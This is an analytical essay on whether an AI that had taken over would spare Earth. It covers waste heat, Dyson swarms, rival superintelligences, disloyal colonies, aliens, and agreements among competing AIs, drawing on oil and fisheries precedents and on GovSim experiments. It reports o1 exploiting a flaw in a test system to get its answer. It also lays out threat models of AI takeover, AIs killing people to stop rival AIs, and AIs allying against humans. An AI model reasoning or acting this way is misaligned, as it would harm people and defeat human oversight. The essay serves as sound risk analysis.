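Mercury may be a better source of material for a swarm than Earth, but this does not protect Earth from an AI that cares about nothing on it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks whether a resource yields more than it takes to collect, and a bigger supply elsewhere doesn't change the answer.

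Factories on Earth easily pass his test, since each would produce as much as it took to build in about a year. An indifferent AI would keep building them while it also built on Mercury, and would stop only when heat or a shortage of materials meant the next factory would produce less than it took to build. Machines tolerate much higher temperatures than people do, so the surface would probably become deadly to people before the AI stopped.

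Earth's rock would also be worth using for a while. With perfectly efficient launchers, a collector made from it would take about two days to collect the energy spent on lifting its material. After the swarm was complete, extra collectors would catch no more light, and the AI would want the rock only for other things, such as computers.

Yudkowsky applies the same argument to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that an AI with no interest in people would not give up the small fraction of sunlight that Earth needs. If the AI did care about people, he adds, the size of the solar system wouldn't matter much, because a human body runs on about 100 watts. All of humanity would need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

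He also responds to the idea that people could pay for their sunlight. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything, which economists call comparative advantage. But this assumes that the weaker side goes on existing. If an AI could produce more with the sunlight than people could, it would gain more by taking the light than by trading. He points out that horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

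This seems right for a completely indifferent AI. But Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AI wants as much energy as it can get. He spends much of the essay defending that assumption, partly with the case of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky argues that companies train models to solve hard problems, and that the training rewards persistence. He argues that if a company built an AI that was content with a solar panel in the woods, it would count the AI as a failure and build another.

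The example is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a task it is given. It's weaker evidence that an AI in charge of the world would want all the Sun's energy, because a model can work hard on a task that has an end. Greenblatt allows that AIs might not want rapid expansion at all, perhaps because they dislike change.

If Earth would be used first, the number of AIs matters a great deal, because a single ambitious competitor could fill the planet. If each AI independently had a one-in-five chance of being easygoing, Earth would have a one-in-five chance of being spared rapid expansion under a sole owner, and a one-in-3,125 chance with five competitors that could not restrain each other.

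Companies train AIs in similar ways, so real AIs would probably resemble one another and the gap would be smaller than that. Yudkowsky also doubts that an easygoing AI would stay harmless. He writes that if it could build a more energetic machine to do its work, that might be the laziest thing for it to do. An AI with little interest in the rest of the universe might still have plans for Earth. Christiano mentions that it might want to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre.

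## Rivals that a sole owner would still face

The comparison so far has assumed that a sole owner cannot lose what it has, so in the waiting rule h, the yearly chance that somebody else takes an unused resource, is zero. An AI that had just taken over might be less sure of its position. The people it had defeated had already built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and might build another. Copies of itself that it sent to distant stars might stop obeying it. Aliens might be spreading towards the same galaxies.

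Whether any of these rivals would make the AI use Earth sooner depends on how much more it would lose to them by waiting. Without rivals, a patient sole owner loses one part in 5.5 billion of everything it could reach for each year it delays. Because that loss is so small, even a rival that posed a very small risk could matter far more.

### People who could build another AI

Soares gives a separate reason for an AI to kill everyone in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People might have no chance against a superintelligence themselves, but they could build another one, which could be a real problem for the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to make everything it builds safe against whatever they might create. It could instead monitor everyone closely enough to stop any attempt, but people would keep trying to evade the monitoring.

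This worry is more serious for an AI with no other rivals, because a newcomer of equal power would take half of a sole owner's resources, compared with an eleventh of what each of ten equal AIs has. The newcomer would also restart the race that sole ownership had ended. For a patient sole owner, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half of everything is as bad as delaying its whole expansion by 2.75 million years.

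Christiano replied in the same discussion that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would hardly need to. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter suggested giving each person several superintelligent police, who could also run the places where people lived. The commenter thought the police would use little energy compared with people's own bodies and would be more copies of the secure machines the AI already used everywhere else.

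Guards running on today's hardware would use much more energy than that. A high-end AI chip draws about a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body. If the guards for each person drew ten kilowatts, guarding eight billion people would take 8 × 10^13 watts.

| Size of the AI's industry | Power | Share needed for guards |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 watts | Four times the total |
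| Five doublings later | 6 × 10^14 watts | 12% |
| Nine doublings later | 10^16 watts | 0.8% |
| Complete Dyson swarm | 4 × 10^26 watts | One part in 5 trillion |

The commenter is probably right about an AI that has finished expanding. But an AI that had just taken over could not guard everyone this way, and for the first few years the guards would use a noticeable share of its industrial capacity.

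It could probably manage with far fewer guards, though. Training a powerful AI takes a great many specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. An AI that controlled the data centres and chip factories would mainly have to stop people from building new ones.

A second superintelligence would also start with very little. Suppose its makers had secretly given it 1% of the energy that humanity uses now. By the ninth doubling, the first AI's industry would be 50,000 times larger than the newcomer's. In the pause model, an AI that grows no faster than its rival never gains on it, so the newcomer would have to be far better at using its machines to catch up. Soares's argument is strongest if a sudden jump in intelligence could make up for that gap. But the first AI would have had longer to make the same discoveries, and it would be much better than people at designing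 the next AI.

People therefore pose the greatest danger to the AI around the time of the takeover, when it is still weak. Christiano and Soares disagree less about this period than about what follows it. One of Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths is that weak AIs might not be able to be sure people were harmless without killing them. An AI that reasoned this way would act within days or weeks.

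It would not need to use up Earth, however. An AI could kill everyone and then leave the forests and oceans alone for thousands of years, since building factories on farmland would do little to protect it from people it had already disarmed. Fear of a second superintelligence is a strong reason to expect deaths after a takeover but a weak reason to expect the planet to become uninhabitable. The reverse is true of competing AIs, whose race could ruin the planet while some people survived in shelters.

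### Colonies that stop obeying

An AI that spread to other galaxies could not supervise its copies there. If it sent a question to a colony in the Andromeda galaxy, the answer would arrive about five million years later. If its colonies began to compete with one another, they might bring back the kind of race that sole ownership was supposed to prevent.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race. It treats space as a desert with a few "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony using local resources. The colony then builds a launch site and sends out more seeds. Some break down or hit dust on the way, and more fail the farther they fly. If a colony has the resources for N seeds and must launch A of them for one to survive, it founds N/A new colonies on average.

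Nobody in the model can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

These assumptions determine how colonies at the frontier behave. Suppose the next oasis is ten light years away, the flight takes 20 years and one seed in ten survives it. A colony can launch ten seeds after 30 years of growth and 1,000 after 80. If it waits 80 years, it founds 100 new colonies, and its frontier advances ten light years per century. If it launches after 30 years, it founds only one, but its frontier advances 20 light years per century.

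The hasty line does not grow in number, but it always reaches the frontier first, so in the long run only lines like it remain there. An even hastier line would die out. A colony that launched after 25 years, for example, could build only about six seeds, and on average fewer than one would survive. The frontier therefore settles at the fastest speed at which each colony can still replace itself, meaning that on average one of its seeds survives to found another.

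The same selection favours tougher seeds. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that can travel twice as far at the same risk has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it. Hanson calculates that a million of these are worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

Hanson also shows that colonists of this kind should not leave the solar system until growth at home has started to slow, if colonisation spreads in a steady wave or if seeds at the frontier face the same risk in every light year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of growth adds more to a colony's seeds than the lost year takes away. If growth is speeding up and waiting is worthwhile this year, it will be even more worthwhile next year. Economic growth has tended to speed up over human history, so he expects such colonists to leave only after that trend reverses.

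Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonies that grow as fast as they can without caring what happens to the oasis they settled once their seeds have left. If an AI behaved like this, its industry would keep doubling until it ran short of energy or materials, which might not happen until it had a Dyson swarm. Its waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before then unless most of the growth took place in space.

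But Hanson finds that colonists in a hurry could leave vast resources unused in regions settled long ago, because the few who remained there would rush after the frontier instead of starting slow mining projects. Factories on Earth's surface would help an AI in a similar hurry grow quickly, but taking the whole planet apart would be much slower, so it might never do so.

### Why colonies would not hurry their owner

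A sole owner would probably not behave like this at the start. Hanson derives his colonists' behaviour from a long process of selection, which an AI that had just taken over Earth would not have been through. He says the earliest colonists would behave this way only if they already had the preferences that selection would eventually favour, or if they wanted their descendants to be the ones selected.

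The race would not pressure a sole owner to hurry either, because every seed would start from the same place. If the AI launched four years late to spare Earth, its fastest and slowest colonies would all leave four years late, and neither group would gain on the other. The AI would lose only the galaxies that went out of reach in the meantime.

A part of the AI might slip away early, however, and claim stars for itself. Hanson thinks that while the centre was still growing or improving its technology quickly, it could overrun the deserters with later, richer and more advanced expeditions. Suppose a rogue group left for Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, at half the speed of light. It would arrive after almost nine years. If the owner noticed and launched a year later at 90% of the speed of light, its probes would get there less than six years after the rogues had left. Once growth at home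 slowed, later expeditions would no longer have much advantage, and the centre would lose control of the frontier. The owner would therefore have the firmest control during its industrial expansion, which sparing Earth would delay.

The copies might also stay loyal. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives several reasons why advanced AIs could keep the same values for a very long time. They need not age or die, error-correcting codes can protect their goals, and somebody could restore an earlier version of an AI whose goals had changed. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't work on a colony the owner could no longer reach, but the other reasons would still apply, and each colony could check its neighbours.

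Hanson accepts that colonists could expand as slowly as they liked if a strong central government kept them all nearly the same for a million years and each policed its neighbours. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will describe at least 5% of our descendants well. This modest claim gives an AI little reason to plan its first years around a race to colonise.

The number of generations matters too, because selection needs many of them. Sandberg points out that the 1998 model involves short hops, whereas probes sent directly to other galaxies would pass through very few generations. A line that crossed our galaxy in hops of 50 light years would go through about 2,000 generations, compared with one for a probe that flew straight to a distant galaxy. Hanson assumes that no seed could reliably travel a million light years in a single voyage, but nobody has tested this.

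### How much a race between colonies would waste

An AI might still worry that its colonies would waste the galaxies it sent them to. The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* refers to colonists using more and more of the resources they reach in order to travel slightly faster.

Sandberg does not think speed could use up that much. The solar system has enough resources to launch probes to every reachable target at 87% of the speed of light. By his calculation, launching them at a speed only one part in 20 million billion slower than light would require material from a region 464 times as wide. That is about 100 million times the energy, or at most 100 million solar systems. At least 10^21 stars are within reach, so even this extreme speed would use no more than a ten-trillionth of them. Dust and radiation would probably destroy ordinary probes at speeds well below this.

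A colony would not have to give up its own aims to keep pace either. It could race as hard as the others and use its stars for something else after the frontier had moved on. Its probes would only need to carry some extra instructions. If these slowed a probe by one part in 100 billion, it would be 18 days late after a journey of five billion light years. The delay would stay small because the expansion of space limits how far any probe can go. However, this plan requires colonies to be patient enough to save their resources while the race lasts.

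Besides making probes faster, a colony could use its resources to send more of them to the same place, or to arm them. Sandberg compares probes at the speed limit to "lottery tickets", since each extra one adds to the chance of getting there first. Suppose two colonies want the same galaxy, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each does best by spending resources worth a quarter of the galaxy, so together they waste half its value. With ten colonies, each spends 9% and together they waste 90%, the same kind of loss as on an overcrowded fishing ground.

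It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. Colonies would waste almost nothing if a few probes at top speed are enough to settle who gets a galaxy, but they might waste most of their resources if extra probes or weapons keep improving their chances. Sandberg himself warns that colonies far apart can't enforce agreements, and that settlement could be very wasteful if they don't have good rules in place before they lose contact.

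An AI that took this warning seriously would have a reason to delay its first launch, because it would want to be sure its copies would stay loyal when it could not correct them later. A year of checking would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected waste by more than one part in 5.5 billion. The prospect of rebellious colonies would therefore tend to give Earth more time.

A race between colonies could also reach the solar system if a colony attacked it. Assadi discusses when competition forces communities into things that almost nobody would have chosen, using farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. He names three conditions that could prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong agreements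 between the competitors, and a strong advantage for defenders. If defence is easy enough, local authorities can ignore what their competitors do.

Hanson makes roughly this assumption about oases, that even a moderately developed one could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If that is right, the owner could keep Earth as a nature reserve for as long as it liked while its colonies raced elsewhere. Even if it ignored the race, it would keep its home and lose only unclaimed stars. But Hanson also thinks long-distance weapons that destroy an oasis might be within an attacker's means and harder to defend against, so an enemy that couldn't capture Earth might still destroy it.

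### Aliens heading for the same galaxies

Assadi notes that competition would return whenever civilisations from different planets met, though he sets the problem aside. Even complete control over people and colonies would not protect a sole owner from that competition.

Sandberg estimates that if such civilisations are scattered at random with a density λ, the average distance from one to its nearest neighbour is about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3). At a thousandth of the density, the distance is ten times as long. He concludes that a civilisation trying to claim space before aliens do should concentrate on places about λ^(−1/3) away, because there is little to claim closer than that and aliens will probably have taken what lies farther away.

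Suppose an AI and its nearest alien neighbour, D light years apart, set out towards each other at the same time at almost the speed of light. They would meet halfway, so the AI's territory would have a radius of D/2. If the AI started a year late, they would meet half a light year closer to its home, which reduces the radius by a fraction of 1/D. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the AI would lose about 3/D of its territory.

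The next table applies this to different densities, using Ord's figure of 20 billion galaxies within 16.5 billion light years. It somewhat overstates the loss because it treats every neighbour as if it were as close as the nearest one. The last column gives the delay that would make the AI lose a billionth of its territory.

| Expanding civilisations | Distance to the nearest | Share lost by a year's delay | Delay that loses a billionth |
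|---|---|---|---|
| One per thousand galaxies | 54 million light years | 1 part in 18 million | 1 week |
| One per million galaxies | 540 million light years | 1 part in 180 million | 2 months |
| One per billion galaxies | 5.4 billion light years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 22 months |
| None within reach | | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 5.5 years |

Aliens could therefore affect whether an AI leaves Earth alone for a year or so, but only if it cared extremely little about people. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them would wait two months instead of five and a half years if it expected one expanding civilisation per million galaxies. Moving industry into space might take four years, so two months would be too short to spare Earth that way, though it might be long enough to build shelters. An AI willing to give up a millionth could wait 180 years even with aliens at that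 density.

A one-month pause would lose the AI a millionth of its territory if an alien rival set out at the same time from about 250,000 light years away, a tenth of the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation that close. Hanson notes that no strong radio signals reach Earth steadily from nearby stars, and that any civilisations around those stars collect less than 1% of their star's light. Sandberg adds that if fast-expanding civilisations prevent others from arising, our existence is evidence that they aren't very common.

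However, an empty sky is weak evidence against very fast aliens. If a civilisation expanded towards us from a million light years away at 99% of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion would reach us only 10,000 years before its probes did. An AI might therefore think there was a small chance that aliens were already close. If they were, it would lose a larger share of its future by waiting, but it would also have much less territory left to win. A year's delay would lose the AI a thousandth of that territory if the alien frontier were about 3,000 light years away.

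Aliens might even give an AI a reason to preserve people. In the discussion of his post, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store human minds and sell them to aliens later. Another participant suggested that with many alien civilisations, at least a few might care about people even if most did not. At one civilisation per million galaxies, about 20,000 would be within reach. A higher density of civilisations would increase both the losses from delay and the number of possible buyers. But the AI could probably make such a sale with only a recording, so this would not protect Earth or the people living on it. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, is more hopeful that trade with aliens would keep people alive.

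Of the three rivals, only people could make a sole owner act within weeks, and it could deal with them without damaging the planet. Its own colonies would give it no reason to hurry before it launched them. If there were one expanding alien civilisation per million galaxies, the longest delay an AI would accept would be about 30 times shorter than without aliens. That would be too little time to move industry off Earth if the AI would give up only a billionth of its resources for people, but more than enough if it would give up a millionth.

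## When competing AIs agree to hold back

Hanson's colonists race because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. Competing AIs that had just taken over Earth would be close enough to watch one another, so they might be able to agree not to race. They could divide territory into fixed shares, much as the US government divided the Alaskan halibut catch. They could also limit how fast each AI's industry grows, or keep new industry off Earth altogether.

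If every AI kept such an agreement, none would fall behind by waiting, and each would lose as little from the delay as a sole owner would. If industry doubled every 1.2 years, an AI that stopped growing for four years to move off Earth while an equal rival kept growing would end up with 9% of all industry instead of half. If both stopped, each would lose only about one part in 1.4 billion of everything it could ever reach.

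### What each AI gains by cheating

Suppose A and B are equally large and agree to stop building for the length of one doubling while they move their factories. Let 100 points stand for everything they could ever own. In the pause model, an AI that stops alone ends up with a third of the total. Suppose that if neither stops, they waste a tenth of everything on weapons and hurried construction, leaving each with 45 points.

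| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 33, B gets 67 |
| A races | A gets 67, B gets 33 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

A and B would both rather have 50 points than 45, so both want the agreement. But each gets more by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A and B would not keep a promise to hold back unless something enforced it.

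The agreement could hold if the AIs cared a lot about Earth. Say each values an intact Earth at 20 points, and Earth stays intact only if both hold back. Each then gets 70 points by keeping the agreement and 67 by cheating. A would still do better to race if it expected B to race, so the two would need some reason to trust each other. Each AI would also have to value an intact Earth at 17 points or more, about a third of what it owns, and Greenblatt doubts that most AIs would give up even a thousandth of what they own for it.

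The table overstates the temptation because it leaves out the possibility that B notices. In practice, B would start racing as soon as it found out, and A would keep only the head start it had gained by then.

| Time before B responds | Points A gains if industry doubles every year | Points A gains if industry doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 1 week | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 17 |
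| 3 months | 4.3 | 39 |

These gains don't account for what the race that follows would waste. If the race wastes a tenth of everything, A must cheat unnoticed for nearly four months with annual doubling, or about ten days with monthly doubling, to come out ahead. So even AIs with no interest in Earth might keep an agreement if they wanted to avoid the waste and could catch cheats quickly.

Adding more AIs makes cheating more tempting but also easier to punish. If one of ten equal AIs cheated for a whole doubling, its share of all industry would rise from 10% to 18%, while each of the others would lose about a tenth of its share. The other nine together would still be four and a half times the cheat's size, but each might prefer to let the rest do the fighting.

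### Catching a runaway

How soon the others noticed a violation would depend on what they had agreed. A large factory on Earth's surface gives off heat that satellites can detect, so a ban on industry there would be fairly easy to check. A limit on growth would be harder to check, because an AI could build underground or on a distant asteroid, or spend the pause designing better machines on computers it already had. If it hid a plant a thousandth the size of its visible industry, the plant would match that industry after ten doublings. The others would have ten years to find the plant before then if it doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every month.

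Competing AIs that agree to hold back must be able to catch a cheat as well as detect one. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (March 1998), Hanson replied to the programmer Wei Dai, who had asked how enforceable property rights would change the model of a colonisation race. Hanson argued that without property rights, colonisation already happens at the fastest possible speed, so enforceable rights could only slow it down. Some colonists might then slip ahead of the slower wave. Hanson called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma's land before it officially opened. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If the resources needed doubled with each year of lead, for example, catching a runaway with a twenty-year lead would take about a million times as much as catching one that had just left.

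Dai suggested that colonists could treat all descendants of a violator as outlaws and attack them wherever they met. Hanson answered that colonists would then have to outlaw every probe that could not prove its ancestry, and that runaways who stayed in front might not care. Dai also thought that if related colonists held large stretches of the frontier, violations might happen only where two such regions met. Hanson agreed that this might make enforcement easier inside a region, but expected each region to keep fearing that its neighbours would get ahead.

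AIs that had just taken over would face a smaller version of this problem. They could reach a runaway factory on Mercury in about three and a half months. By then it would have grown elevenfold if it doubled every month, or by about a fifth if it doubled every year. But the more strictly the other AIs kept to a slow pace, the smaller the force they could send after it, so they would probably need to build a joint force before they stopped growing.

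Dai thought the simplest case would be perfect property rights, where the colonists divide everything before they leave home and then each plan their own expansion. People have often tried to divide a shared resource in advance and found it hard.

### Why oil companies failed to agree

The drilling rushes that Hotelling described happened because, under US law, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out. The rushes also released the gas pressure that pushes oil to the surface, which left much of the oil permanently trapped. Under the remedy, called unitisation, one company runs the whole field and all the leaseholders share the net revenue in fixed proportions. The operator then has the same reasons to be careful as a sole owner would.

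The gains could be very large. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite a trade journal's estimate that early unitisation, which means running a field as a single unit, would recover two to five times as much oil from one common type of field. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, the companies could not agree on a single unit and formed 28. They drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to keep oil from crossing them, at a cost of more than $150 million.

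Even so, most of the oil in Texas and Oklahoma came from fields without a complete agreement.

| State | How companies formed a unit | Share of oil from fully unitised fields, 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, mostly federal land | Usually agreed before anyone found oil | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | Operators with 63% of the acreage could force the rest to join | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Every company had to agree | 0% | 20% |

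Libecap and Wiggins compared the three states over these 28 years, allowing for the size of their fields and how depleted they were. They estimate that, compared with the Texas rules, the federal rules in Wyoming raised the share of a state's oil under complete agreements by 58 percentage points, and Oklahoma's rules raised it by 37. With only three states, anything else unusual about Wyoming would also affect the 58-point estimate. Companies on older federal fields, where drilling had started before talks did, still ran into the same trouble as companies in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, was discovered in 1917 but did not have a unit until 1939.

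The talks failed mainly because the companies disagreed about what each lease was worth. They had to fix the shares permanently, because nobody could later tell which lease a barrel had come from. Each company knew more about its own part of the field than the others, who had no good way to check its claims. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Small companies with a few very productive leases were the most likely to hold out. Before anyone had drilled, however, no company knew whether a simple formula would favour it, so they could all concentrate on the field's total value.

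How much each competing AI would win in a race corresponds to the value of a lease. Each AI would know things about its own designs that its rivals could not verify. An AI whose prospects were better than it could prove would have reason to hold out, especially if it was small and growing fast. No higher authority could impose a 63% rule, although a strong enough majority could threaten the rest. Texas therefore seems the closest comparison. Companies there usually agreed late, after years of production had shown what each lease was worth. If AIs agreed only after industry had doubled ten times, it would be too late for Earth's climate.

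AIs may have options that oil companies lacked. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes several superintelligences that can each write down their own values exactly. They build a successor whose aims are a weighted sum of theirs, check its code and hand it everything they own. This would replace competing AIs with a sole owner, much as a unit operator replaces rival drillers. It would also prevent cheating, because the original AIs would have no resources left. But they would still have to agree on the weights, the same question that held up the Prentice field for nine years. The essay also acknowledges that one of them might try to sabotage the successor while they build it.

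Members would have to renegotiate their shares when newcomers joined. Federal oil units could take in neighbouring leases when drilling showed that those leases also held oil. AIs could not safely admit newcomers as freely, because an AI can copy itself. If ten AIs had agreed on equal shares for every member, one that split into ten would hold ten of the nineteen shares. Scott Alexander similarly rules out one vote per machine in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, because an AI could create 100 million voters to win a close election.

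The AIs could instead base shares on size at a fixed date, but they would then have a reason to grow as fast as possible before that date, as halibut fishermen did before their quotas. An AI that arrived afterwards would also have no share to lose by breaking the agreement.

### Quotas and collapsing fisheries

When people do agree on shares of a resource, they often use it up more slowly. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared fisheries that divided the catch into fixed shares with fisheries that did not, counting a fishery as collapsed once its catch fell below a tenth of its earlier peak. The study used records of more than 11,000 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*. Fisheries with shares were half as likely as the others to have collapsed by 2003,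 and the longer a fishery had used shares, the better its condition.

That last finding makes it more likely that the shares themselves helped. But governments did not hand out quotas at random, and some of the fisheries that received them may have been in better shape to begin with. Macinko and Bromley point out in *Property and Fisheries for the Twenty-First Century* that the Alaskan halibut stock, for example, was not in decline before quotas began in 1995. John Knauss, who had led the US agency responsible for fisheries, described the stock as healthy and objected to the old rules on economic grounds.

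Macinko and Bromley also reject the usual explanation that quotas work by making fish private property. They argue that the race stops simply because somebody assigns each boat its catch in advance. Somebody also has to set the total catch, and the quotas don't do that. Macinko and Bromley quote a similar point from Anthony Scott, the economist who answered Gordon in 1955. Scott wrote that quotas could not protect the fish's environment, which would require sole ownership.

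Competing AIs could agree on who owns what and still make Earth uninhabitable. If each AI had a fixed share of the land, it would not need to rush to build there, but it could still cover its share with factories. To protect people, the AIs would also need a limit on their combined activity, such as a cap on total waste heat, similar to a total catch limit in a fishery.

### AI agents at a shared lake

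Researchers have tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that make decisions over many steps, can share a resource without destroying it. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced a widely used test called GovSim, in which the agents fish from one lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version with the same arithmetic. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each round, every agent secretly chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. If fewer than five units remain, the lake is dead. The game lasts at most twelve rounds.

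If five agents each take ten units from the lake every round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so together they can catch 600 units over the game. If each takes 20 in the first round, they catch 100 and the game is over. An agent that takes 20 while the others take ten gains ten extra units immediately, but the lake has 20 fewer units in the next round.

Most of the 2024 groups emptied the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models that could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models avoided emptying the lake more often, which might suggest that the problem will disappear as models improve.

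More recent results make that doubtful. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes AI agents that defeat their own purposes by drawing too much from a shared energy supply. It also cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing an agreement among AIs. Its five agents share a lake, and they discuss rules for it, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish between agents or expel an agent. In one version the lake can only just feed all five, and in a harsher one fishing alone cannot feed them all. The agents readily drafted laws that would have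 saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them. The agents voiced ethical concerns throughout, and the experimenters could steer how willing they were to sacrifice themselves or others.

This result could be good or bad for people. Agents that hesitate to expel anyone may also be slow to punish cheating, so their agreements might not last. But agents that worry about harming one another differ from the indifferent AIs that would ruin Earth as a side effect, though an AI that had escaped human control might no longer have those scruples.

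The lake also differs from an industrial race in ways that probably make cooperation easier. An agent that cheats once gets one larger catch but no lasting lead. Experimenters also often fill a group with copies of the same model, which may find it easier to predict each other than AIs from rival companies would. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses copies to keep differences in ability from affecting the results. Its models, which include GPT-4.1, are well behind the best of late 2026. So failures at the lake are a warning, but success there would not show that rival AIs could hold back from industrial expansion.

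### Agreements that leave people out

Better cooperation among AIs might not help people. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter objected that Soares had assumed a single AI in charge of the world. Another asked what difference that made, since several AIs could divide the universe among themselves "and forget to include humanity in negotiations". Others replied that AIs could also trade with people, and that nobody had shown why AIs would reach deals more easily with each other than with humans.

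Another commenter thought that several AI groups might well coexist, but expected them to cooperate in taking power from people and settle their own differences later. The commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

A possible reason, given in *A Common-Sense Case*, is that strong parties talk to each other more often than to weak ones and understand each other better. In its example, a clever member of a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonising nations trap the other in return for protection. The nations hate each other but meet all the time, and the secret gets out because hints about the plot are useful in their other quarrels. The second nation then makes the first a better offer than the tribe could, and the two divide the territory. A commenter objected that AIs with some concern for people would be more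 likely to ally around that concern, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War.

In an essay that draws on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, Alexander asks why Native Americans still have any land. One reason is that enough Europeans came to object to killing or displacing all of them. Another is that taking what little they had left would have caused more trouble than it was worth. Today, other minorities would also oppose a government that stripped Native Americans of their rights, because their own rights might be next.

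AIs might not share the moral objections, and people would be less able to cause trouble as the AIs grew. The fear of being next depends on how varied the AIs are. Alexander describes a future in which between three and ten companies each train one main model, and all the copies of a model share its values. Each model's copies would then form a united faction, and the factions would deal with each other by treaty and wouldn't need laws that protect minorities. Still, he thinks a faction that valued people slightly might speak up for them. Kokotajlo put the chance that misaligned AIs would keep something like today's legal system, and protect people under it, at about 5%.

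### Who would ask for Earth

An agreement that only slows growth postpones the damage to Earth. Suppose two AIs that could double their industry every month agree to double it once a year. Waste heat then reaches a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs after nine years instead of nine months, and neither AI has a reason to stop there. AIs that only wanted to avoid a wasteful race would choose whatever terms suited their own growth. They would leave Earth alone only if at least one party to the agreement asked for that.

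In a race, a single ambitious competitor can fill the planet whatever the others do. But if every AI has to sign an agreement, a single AI that cares about people might be enough to protect Earth, because it can insist on that as a condition of signing. If each AI independently had a one-in-five chance of caring enough to do this, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five would, compared with 20% for a single dominant AI. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because real AIs would probably resemble each other.

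If the AI that cared about Earth threatened to walk away from a deal, the threat would not be very convincing, since the race that followed would destroy the planet it wanted to protect. It would do better to compensate the others. If the five AIs were equal and patient, and sparing Earth delayed them by four years, each would lose one part in 1.4 billion of its resources. Covering all five losses would take one part in 280 million of the caring AI's resources. But if the others discounted the future by 1% a year, each would want about 4% of its holdings in compensation, and compensating all four would take about 16% of the caring AI's own.

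An AI with no interest in people might also pretend to want Earth intact so that the others would offer it something to drop the demand. As with oil leases, the others could not easily check this claim. If they could defeat an AI that did care about people without much loss, they would not need its agreement.

The AIs could have other reasons to include Earth in such an agreement. They might agree to clear it of industry because none of them wants a rival's factories next to its own. Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that AIs could benefit from keeping human allies during a transitional period, which gives them some reason to kill fewer people.

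People could also negotiate for themselves while AIs still needed something from them. Alexander expects people's power relative to AIs to start high and then decline, so people would get the best terms early, as oil companies did before drilling. But people could not enforce those terms after a takeover, and would have to rely on at least one powerful AI that wanted the others to keep the bargain.

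## What a delay would be worth to people on Earth

A sole owner might leave Earth alone for a while without caring whether people live. It might still be studying living things, or checking that its copies will stay loyal before it launches them. It might start using Earth a few years later, perhaps after moving people into shelters or recording their minds. Or it might leave the planet habitable for good.

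People alive today can expect to live about another 45 years on average. A four-year delay, about as long as an AI might need to move its industry off Earth, would give each person at most four of those years. A one-in-ten chance of lasting survival would give each person about 4.5 years on average, even without counting anyone born later. A short delay therefore matters mostly because it might become permanent.

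### A few more years

People might not live through the whole delay, because an owner can leave the planet intact and still cause their deaths. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter thought a superintelligence would find it easier to destroy all human technology than to kill everyone, since eight billion people without it would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter conceded that most people depend on global supply chains, so the result might be just as bad for them. An owner that shut down ports and power stations for its own security could cause a famine within months, even if the planet stayed habitable for centuries.

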